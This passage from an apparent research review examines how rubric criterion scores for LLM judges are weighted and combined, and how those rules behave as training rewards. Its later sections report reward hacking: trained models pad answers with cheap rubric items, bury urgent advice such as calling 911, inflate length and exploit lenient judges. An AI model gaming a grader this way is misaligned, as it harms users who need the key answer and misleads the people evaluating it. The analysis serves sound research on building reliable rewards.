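If people have given overall verdicts on a set of texts, researchers can look for the rule for combining criterion scores that best predicts those verdicts, instead of using weights that a rubric writer chose. They usually collect criterion scores from an LLM judge, fit a rule to some of the human verdicts, test it on the remaining texts, and compare it with a plain average of the scores. If fitted weights predict the verdicts better than the average does, equal weighting was at least part of the problem. A weighted sum is itself the wrong kind of rule if one that allows interactions between criteria predicts the verdicts better than the best weighted sum.

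Fitting recovers the weights easily when graders added up points. Rao and Callison-Burch had exam data that recorded which criteria each student met and the total score, but not the points per criterion, so they estimated the points by regression. On three of the four questions, the estimates explained at least 98.5 percent of the variance in scores and clustered around one or two points per criterion. On the other question, they explained only 54.2 percent, partly because 13 students had received all nine points with every criterion marked as unmet. The graders had judged those answers correct as a whole and skipped the checklist, so no set of weights could reproduce their scores.

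### Early fitted models

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, fitted a rule to ratings of conversations with IT-help chatbots. Three of 24 annotators rated each of 250 artificial conversations from 1 to 4 for overall user satisfaction, and also answered eight narrower questions about qualities such as naturalness and conciseness. GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions one at a time, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each permitted answer. A small neural network then used all those probabilities to predict what a particular annotator would say. Its first layer computes

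$$z_1=\sigma\big((W_1+W_1^a)[1;x]\big)$$

where $x$ contains the probabilities, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $W_1$ holds parameters shared by all annotators and $W_1^a$ adjusts them for annotator $a$. The later layers have the same kind of adjustment.

The network's typical error on overall satisfaction was below half a point, about half the error of GPT-3.5's own overall rating. Adjusting that rating to each annotator, without using the eight other questions, helped, but Hashemi and colleagues say it still worked poorly. The criteria therefore contained information that the LLM's overall rating lacked. The network could also learn curves, interactions and each annotator's rating habits, so its success does not show which of these it needed.

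Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, kept the weighted sum but let its weights change with the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, scores an answer on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads only the prompt and sets the weights, so that safety can count heavily when someone asks about something dangerous and hardly at all in a maths problem. The final score is

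$$R=\sum_i g_i(x)\,(r_i-\lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}})$$

where $r_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $g_i(x)$ its weight for prompt $x$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. A standard preference-trained model of the same size scored 83.6, and GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 84.2. But ArmoRM also learned from ratings on the separate criteria, and the results include no version with fixed weights, so the improvement could come from the extra data, the length correction or the changing weights.

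*EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of e-commerce writing, comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. It fitted weights to human preferences and tested them on new queries. A single set of weights agreed with 85.15 percent of preferences, separate weights for each category of task with 87.09 percent, and separate weights for each task with 88.96 percent. The task-specific weights were 6.44 points better than equal weights, which puts equal weights at about 82.5 percent. More than half of that gain came from letting the weights vary between tasks. Researchers who fit a single set of weights to many kinds of writing could easily conclude that weights hardly matter.

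### A direct test for interactions

In *EcomWriteBench* and ArmoRM, the score for each prompt is still a sum. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared sums with a more flexible rule. Ten LLM judges each scored 2,000 answers on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. A language model then gave each answer an overall score while playing one of 14 personas, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, chosen at random. The researchers fitted the rules on 80 percent of the answers and tested them on the rest.

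| Rule | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Average of ten judges, fixed scale | 49.8% |
| Average of ten judges, fitted scale | 54.4% |
| Additive model | 57.5% |
| Neural network | 57.8% |

The additive model fits a separate curve to each score and adds up the results, so unlike the neural network, it cannot represent interactions between scores. The gap between the two models is therefore a direct estimate of what interactions add, and at 0.3 percentage points it is practically zero. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 personas as the target, the additive model did slightly better than the neural network, 69.5 to 69.0 percent.

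The rest of the table is also less impressive than it looks. Fitting a new scale to the average accounts for 4.6 of the 8 points between the fixed average and the network. This brings the numbers closer to the personas' scores but cannot change which of two answers ranks higher.

Still, this is weak evidence about people. The network had to learn any interactions from 1,600 noisy examples, and a rule that matters only for rare answers, such as confident wrong ones, would barely affect the variance explained. Noise in the judges' scores also makes interactions harder to detect than simple effects. If 70 percent of the variance in each of two unrelated scores is real, only 49 percent of the variance in the product of their deviations from average is real. Some of the nonlinearity may already be in the scores, because the truthfulness judge's instructions cap any answer with a false core claim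 at 0.9 out of 4. Given the test result, a large, common interaction between these ten scores is unlikely, at least for simulated raters.

Evidence from human reviewers, however, counts against a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analyses 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score papers on several criteria and give an overall rating. The researchers fitted a rule for predicting the overall rating from the criterion scores. They required only that a better criterion score never lower the rating, and used an adjustable penalty to pull the rule towards a weighted sum. The rule predicted held-out ratings best with no penalty, and an exact weighted sum predicted them worst. That result could arise even if each criterion affected the rating independently, as long as the effects were nonlinear. But the researchers also found that the effect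 of raising one criterion score depended substantially on the others.

With so many reviews, even a small departure from a sum would be detectable, so the worst rule may be only slightly worse than the best. Still, the reviews suggest that people combine criteria in ways a sum doesn't capture. The simulated study may have had too little data to detect this, or its personas may not have behaved like people.

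### Discounting criteria that overlap

Fitting weights requires preference labels, which are expensive. Several methods proposed in 2026 are meant to improve on equal weights without such labels. Yang and colleagues, for instance, define the task as estimating weights from the prompt and the rubric alone, before seeing any answers.

Shen and colleagues instead set weights using the correlations between criteria. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, splits it into narrower ones. It also filters out criteria that overlap or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. On JudgeBench this raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. Repeated splitting is likely to leave some related criteria even after filtering, which is why the weights take correlation into account.

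The argument for them treats each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. Let $\mu_k$ be criterion $k$'s edge, meaning how far its votes lean towards the better answer on average, and let the matrix $\Sigma$ record how strongly the criteria's errors vary together. If every criterion has a positive edge and the errors are not too extreme, the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong answer is at most

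$$\exp\left(-\frac12\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right).$$

Heavy weights on criteria that make the same mistakes increase the denominator and weaken the guarantee. The weights that minimise the bound are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but estimating $\mu$ would require labelled preferences. Shen and colleagues therefore transform the scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which statisticians call whitening, and weight the transformed scores equally. In terms of the original scores, the weights are

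$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1 .$$

Suppose two of three criteria correlate at 0.8 and the third is unrelated to them, all with equal variance. The overlapping pair gets 67 percent of the total weight under equal weighting and 60 percent under whitening. If all three criteria had the same edge, the bound would be lowest with 53 percent on the pair, so whitening removes only about half of the pair's excess weight. Even if the two criteria were practically identical, whitening would give them 59 percent.

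The method also estimates $\Sigma$ from unlabelled scores, which mix errors with real differences in quality. Two accurate criteria agree because they are both right, and the method discounts them for agreeing.

The weights helped in practice. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the sum was higher for the better answer. PPE is a set of about 10,200 pairs that users voted on at Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site.

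| Judge and test | Equal weights | Weights from an LLM | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

Whitening gained 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights, but asking a language model to assign the weights gained more than half as much in every row. The PPE results are stronger evidence than the JudgeBench results, because a gain of 3.3 points on JudgeBench is only about 12 of its 350 pairs. With equal weights, JudgeBench accuracy ranged from 66.3 to 70.0 percent depending on when the splitting stopped, and the main results use the stopping rule that did best there. Whitened weights still beat equal weights under all four stopping rules, by 2.8 to 6.8 points.

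### Discounting uncertain verdicts

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* proposes giving a criterion less weight when the judge is unsure of its verdict. In the paper's example, an anxious user asks for help with an interview. A curt answer beats a warm one by four criteria to three because the judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone. If the judge was unsure about the tone, giving that verdict less weight could put the warm answer ahead.

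The method, called uncertainty-aware rubric weighting, works as follows:

1. The judge checks each criterion six times, with six paraphrases of the instructions, and the majority verdict counts.
2. The researchers do the same for about 2,000 criterion verdicts with known correct labels. For each, they record the distance between the share of "pass" verdicts and the correct label (1 for pass, 0 for fail). A correct unanimous verdict has a distance of 0, and a correct five-to-one verdict has a distance of 1/6.
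3. For a new verdict, they measure the distance between the share of passes and the majority verdict. The weight is approximately the share of the labelled cases with a distance at least that large.
4. They divide the weights by their total and add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets.

A unanimous verdict always gets the full weight of 1 before the division. If 30 percent of the labelled cases had a distance of 1/6 or more, a five-to-one verdict would get 0.3. The technique comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods with guarantees that hold for any model. Here, if the new cases resemble the labelled ones, a correct verdict is guaranteed to get a weight of 0.1 or less at most 10 percent of the time, and likewise for any other threshold. The guarantee does not cover wrong verdicts, and a mistake that the judge repeats under all six paraphrases gets full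 weight.

The weights also don't depend on how important each criterion is. The paper notes that format is usually easy to check and that tone and helpfulness are hard to check, so a sum weighted by certainty will tend to give format more weight.

Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, two answers to the same prompt can have different weights, because the judge may be sure about one and unsure about the other. This can even reverse dominance. In an invented example, with the weights in brackets:

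| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | pass (1) | pass (0.3) | fail (1) | 1.3/2.3 = 0.57 |
| Answer B | pass (1) | fail (0.3) | fail (0.3) | 1/1.6 = 0.63 |

Answer A meets every criterion that answer B meets, plus one more, yet B scores higher because the verdicts that it failed are uncertain. Ranking B higher may be a reasonable guess about which answer is better, but it is hard to explain to someone reading the verdicts.

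Across five benchmarks and three recent judges, the method beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points (median 4.2). Part of the gain came from better verdicts, since the majority of six readings is more reliable than a single reading. With the same majority verdicts, the new weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 7.7 points (median 2.9).

Some of that remainder probably comes from breaking ties. Equal-weight sums of pass/fail scores often tie, and the researchers gave each tie half credit. If 10 percent of pairs tied and the new weights broke those ties correctly 80 percent of the time, accuracy would rise by 3 percentage points without changing the winner of any other pair.

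All of these gains are much smaller than the effect of the criteria themselves. On RubricBench, a benchmark with human-checked rubrics, the three judges reached 78.0 to 80.3 percent with equal weights. With rubrics written by a language model for the same pairs, they reached only 50.1 to 55.8 percent, and the uncertainty weights added little more than a point.

### The same verdicts under different rules

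*From Structure to Validity* compares rules for combining a judge's verdicts on individual criteria while keeping the verdicts themselves fixed. It uses 1,500 cases with expert-written criteria from HealthBench and RubricBench. The hierarchical sum combines criteria in groups, as PaperBench does. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.20 | 73.00 |
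| Weighted sum, whitened weights | 72.20 | 73.27 |
| Hierarchical sum | 72.60 | 71.33 |
| Hierarchical sum, whitened weights | 72.53 | 71.33 |

The only improvement over the weighted sum was 0.27 points, or about four cases in 1,500. The paper concludes that a rubric's effectiveness depends more on its criteria than on how a formula combines them.

This contradicts Shen and colleagues less than it seems to. The "weighted sum" in the first row uses unequal weights, based on a language model's rating of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. In Shen and colleagues' results, whitening beat LLM-assigned weights by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. If whitening changed the outcome in 5 percent of the 1,500 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, so an effect of that size would be easy to miss. Criteria written by experts may also overlap less than those produced by repeated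 splitting, which would leave whitening less to correct. The study shows that two sensible sets of weights performed about equally well, but it does not test equal weights.

### How much better weights could gain

Dawes found that equal weights predicted outcomes about as well as fitted ones, partly because moderate changes in weights hardly change the total. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much reweighting a rubric can change its rankings. If ten criteria are uncorrelated, their weights are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the totals are roughly normal, the weighted and equal-weight totals order about 14 percent of pairs of responses differently. If every two criteria correlate at 0.5, the figure falls to about 4.5 percent.

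Accuracy can change only on those pairs. If the new weights ranked two thirds of them correctly, the gain would be 4.7 points with uncorrelated criteria and 1.5 points with correlated ones. Most of the gains over equal weights fall in or near that range. A gain of 2 or 3 points is therefore compatible with Dawes's finding and also with weights that are clearly better on the pairs where accuracy can change.

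A shortage of conflict pairs could hide such an improvement in data like HUMAINE, where one model usually dominated the other. This explanation is less likely for long rubrics. If each of ten criteria separates two answers and independently favours the better one 70 percent of the time, all ten agree in only 3 percent of pairs. Most pairs are then conflicts, but many split seven to three or eight to two, and almost any reasonable weights pick the same winner in those. How visible an improvement is therefore depends on how many conflicts are close enough for the weights to decide. Reporting accuracy on only the pairs where two rules choose different winners would show whether an improvement was hidden, and would require no new data.

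### Overfitting and borrowed labels

More flexible rules need more labels. On PointRubric, Fan and colleagues trained a small network to choose weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. The network beat equal weights, but they warn that learned weights like these are prone to overfitting. *EcomWriteBench*'s task-specific weights also require preference data for each task.

With few labels, it may be better to learn the criteria than to fit their weights. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose criteria that explained why people preferred one answer to another, check whether a judge using them picked the preferred answer, and revise them if it did not. They then kept a varied subset of the criteria. Criteria learned from 70 preference pairs raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.54 points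 to 80.91 percent. The judge combined the criteria itself, so the result does not test weighted sums, but 70 pairs would be far too few to fit weights for the roughly 60 criteria it used.

A rule fitted to one kind of prompt can also fail on another. In Sprejer and colleagues' additive model, harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least. If nearly all the answers were harmless, their harmlessness scores would have varied too little to affect the overall score much, and a low fitted weight would not show how much harmlessness should count when grading answers to dangerous requests.

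Labels from a model raise a different problem, circularity. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this in their own work, which used one language model's opinions as the target for scores from other language models. If the labelling model and the scoring models all overvalue fluent writing, a rule that rewards fluency will look accurate. The fitted rule would also miss any veto that people apply but the personas don't. Shen and colleagues' filter relies on a similar but milder assumption, that the stronger model's answers are better. They recommend turning the filter off where people might prefer caution or brevity.

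### Raters with different priorities

Human labels rarely come from people who all want the same thing. Suppose half of the raters weight accuracy at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2, the other half do the reverse, and the two criteria are uncorrelated with equal variance. Even if every rater applies their weighted sum without error, the best single formula, which weights the criteria equally, explains only 74 percent of the variance in individual ratings. No interaction or nonlinear rule based on the criterion scores could do better, because the remaining variance depends on which group the rater belongs to.

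If researchers average the two groups' ratings before fitting, the same formula explains 100 percent of the variation, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity gets an average of 0.5 and ranks above one that scores 0.4 on both, although half of the raters prefer the second answer.

Sprejer and colleagues found a similar jump, from 57.5 to 69.5 percent of variance explained, when they predicted the average persona instead of a randomly chosen one, though averaging also removes random noise. For single personas, the figure ranged from 44.2 percent for the child to 69.3 percent for the student. A formula can therefore fit averaged ratings well even if many individual raters would reject it.

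Hashemi and colleagues' solution was to predict each annotator's ratings separately. This requires ratings from everyone whose preferences should count. Their annotators rated about 31 conversations each, so the network still had to learn most of its rule from the group.

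## Training on summed, grouped and whole-list scores

A rule that predicts people's verdicts on existing answers can still make a poor reward, because a model trained on it may learn to exploit weaknesses that none of those answers exposed.

Most of the training studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the rest of a group written for the same prompt. If answer $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, its update depends on its advantage,

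$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.53 because it mentions one more symptom. Its advantage is about 2.6, exactly what it would have been with a score of 1.00. A grading error of 0.03 would hardly matter on a leaderboard. But if padding earns those 0.03 points in many otherwise tied groups, the updates push the model towards padding as hard as if it were worth half the grade.

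### A first comparison

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, for 300 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. An early version of their paper compares summed and whole-list rewards, using rubrics written by two models. The table gives percentage scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
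|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Sum, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Sum, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Whole list, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Whole list, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

On HealthBench, whole-list scoring beat the sum by 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by about 2 points with GPT-4o's. The science gaps were similar or larger, but the science scores had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across four evaluations. In their summary of the paper's published version, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric reward achieved relative improvements over rubric-free ratings of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond.

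Gunjal and colleagues think the judge balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed, hand-set weights do. Errors in judging single criteria could also explain part of the gap, because a sum carries all of them into the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 17 percent of medical criteria and 24 percent of science criteria.

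Rubrics without importance labels did slightly better than labelled ones, 38.8 to 37.2 percent. At least in the early version, that test used whole-list scoring, where the labels are only words in the judge's prompt, so the result does not show that weights are unimportant in a sum. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent, so the judge made some use of the less important items.

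HealthBench grades with a weighted sum, so it resembles the reward used for the models trained on sums, yet those models still scored lower. But a higher HealthBench score does not guarantee a better answer, because a model can raise its score by covering more criteria while its answers get worse in other ways.

### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with about 30 criteria each, using Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the model's answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for the individual question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, and about two of them apply to each question.

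| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped criteria, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (grouped and rewritten) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
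| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. In a repeat run, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint, at step 50.

The grouped reward kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit for a group only if all of its criteria were met. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points (about a third), and whole-list scoring recovered 10.7 (nearly 40 percent). Both also reached higher coverage than the sum, although the sum rewards coverage directly.

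### Why cheap additions pay

Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Sum | Grouped | Whole list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
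| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one unexplained medical term comes out ahead.

A short calculation shows why. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. Under a sum of positive weights, ignoring clipping, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

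which is the same however hard the criterion is to meet. If the criteria belong to a group that earns credit only as a whole, and the model meets each one independently, the rate is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[R]}{\partial p_i}=s\prod_{j\ne i}p_j,$$

where $s$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group.

A group might contain three equally weighted criteria that the model meets with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The hard one might require a correct decision about emergency care, and the easy ones reminders to rest and drink water.

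| Criterion | Rate under a sum | Rate when grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2) | $0.33s$ | $0.9\times0.9\,s=0.81s$ |
| Each easy one (0.9) | $0.33s$ | $0.2\times0.9\,s=0.18s$ |

Raising the hard criterion's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds $0.033s$ to the reward under the sum and $0.081s$ under grouping. An equal increase on an easy criterion adds $0.033s$ under the sum and $0.018s$ under grouping. Grouping therefore rewards progress on the hard criterion 4.5 times as much as equal progress on an easy one. If the hard criterion is difficult enough to learn, though, the easy criteria could still give more reward per unit of effort.

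Grouping can also give a weak model little reward for improving. If the model meets each of the three criteria with probability 0.2, its expected reward rises at a rate of only $0.04s$ as the probability of meeting any one of them increases. When the researchers merged a whole rubric into one pass/fail item, the answers within about two thirds of the answer groups all received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. All-or-nothing credit probably also explains why deleting the key advice lowered scores so little under grouping, since an answer that fails another criterion in the group has already lost that group's credit.

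### Grouping with failure clauses

In ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, a language model groups each rubric's criteria into two to five "dimensions" before training. In medicine, these follow the stages of a consultation. The model also rewrites each dimension as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the dimension fails whatever else the answer contains. The judge passes or fails each dimension as a whole, and the reward is a weighted sum of those verdicts.

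One rubric concerns a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The model reduced its 32 criteria to four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% |

The first dimension fails if the answer does not recommend urgent medical evaluation, but an answer that omits this advice and passes everything else still earns 75 percent of the reward. Strengths in other dimensions can still make up for a failed dimension, though strengths within it cannot. How much the emergency counts depends on how many points the original criteria about it happened to carry.

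ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, above the sum's 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. Its answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. In rubric-free comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over ProRubric 33 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna did so 80 percent of the time, so it is uncertain whether training made the answers better or worse overall.

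The results give little reason to credit strict grouping in particular. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension scored 36.3, and whole-list scoring, which needs no rewriting, scored 36.7. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, less than the variation between ProRubric's own training runs. With the larger Qwen3-8B, whole-list scoring reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and summed scoring 29.5. The researchers therefore claim only that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results is worse, not that the all-or-nothing rule is better.

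Strict grouping also depends on the judge rejecting a criterion when an answer meets only part of it, which LLM judges often fail to do. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that all three frontier models rejected. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. A grouped criterion always has several parts, so a lenient judge could unintentionally bring back partial credit.

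### Length, weights and drift

Length is a possible explanation, since the answers became almost four times as long. Halving the response limit made the summed model's answers 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. At 6,800 characters, they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test alone does not rule out length. The partial-credit version of ProRubric provides stronger evidence against it, because it wrote 11,500 characters per answer, about as many as the model trained on the plain sum, and scored 10 points higher.

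To test the weights, the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which made up 13.5 percent of all criteria. They also removed credit for formatting and duplicate items and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. If the original weights were roughly equal, tripling gave the critical criteria about 38 percent of the positive weight, so the rest could still outweigh them. This moderate reweighting failed, but a weight large enough to act as a veto might have worked.

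A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the untrained model. With the summed reward and a coefficient of 0.01, appropriateness was still only 27.9. Raising the coefficient to 0.04 brought it to 49.3, but most of the gain in coverage disappeared. The paper interprets this as a sign that the penalty helped only by stopping the model from learning. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 was a better compromise, with an appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5.

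The researchers also fine-tuned the model on example answers from the same dataset, each the best of six by rubric score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Selecting answers this way evidently does much less damage than 300 steps of training on a summed reward, though the two methods also differ in who wrote the answers. But fine-tuning lowered the 4B model's GPQA Diamond score from 41.1 to 36.0 percent and the 8B model's by 12 points.

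### Model graders and small models

No clinician graded the trained models' answers. On a separate set of answers with physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern because the study involves very long answers.

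Two other judges scored the same models' appropriateness:

| Judge | Untrained | Sum | Grouped | Whole list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

All three rank training on summed scores last, but they differ on which alternative is best and how much harm remains. By Doubao-lite's scores, whole-list training did almost no harm.

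Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the judge that gave the training rewards, so the model may have learned to write answers that judges from that family pass. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5 percent of the physician criteria. After training on the sum, the share rose to about 45 percent. Some of the apparent harm from the sum may therefore come from the model exploiting a lenient judge.

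The models are also small by current standards, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might meet hard criteria more easily and rely less on easy ones, or it might exploit the reward more effectively. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge wrongly credited about the same share of newly met criteria for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but they did not vary how the reward combined the criteria.

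### Results outside medicine

To compare domains, the researchers trained separate models and scored them on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

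In dialogue, whole-list scoring recovered most of the loss. In science, whole-list scoring and grouping with the original wording each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. Changing how the reward combined the criteria was therefore not enough in science.

The science criteria often require a derivation, so naming a term rarely raises the score. Naming a term left the summed reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited science answers. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. A model can therefore be thorough and accurate while making the answer hard to find.

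The same kind of addition raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, yet training on the sum improved writing, and two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair with a clear winner. The paper does not explain this. Science rubrics also have 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the results cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

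### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal and attributed it to the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on summed scores from a strong judge. On medical prompts, frontier models preferred the trained model 85.8 percent of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one 78.4 percent of the time without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

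Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Another 8.6 percent rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

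An extra experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helps compare the two explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness in medicine with and without the added criterion.

| Reward | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
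| Whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The added criterion raised the score by 7 to 8 points under either reward, and replacing the sum with whole-list scoring raised it by about 10 points with or without that criterion. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but the two changes together still leave the model 10 points below where it started. The added criterion covers nearly what the physician criteria test, so its effect is probably close to the largest that one extra item could have.

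Whole-list scoring may work partly by filling gaps in the rubric. According to the paper, no medical criterion forbade a needless high-risk test, yet adding such a test to an answer lowered its whole-list score by 4.5 points. The judge apparently applied a standard that wasn't in the rubric. If so, some of the benefit comes from better criteria rather than a better way of combining them. Grouping the criteria with their original wording leaves less room for this, so its 8.9-point gain is clearer evidence against summing.

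These explanations suggest different fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as catering to the training judge, and checks for it by comparing that judge's scores with a stronger judge's on the same rubric. A gap between the scores can reveal a lenient training judge, but it would stay small if both judges correctly applied a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

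### What whole-list rewards can hide

Whole-list scores may still reward style. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score on a rubric as

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality. Noise tends to average out over many updates, but a consistent bias does not, and the model can raise its reward by increasing $B$ alone.

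The clearest evidence about whole-list rewards concerns answer length. *Judging the Judges* trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on whole-list scores from each of five judges, using the same rubrics. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 4 percent of the untrained model's answers reached the limit. After training, the share ranged from 16 percent with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge to 97 percent with gpt-oss-120b.

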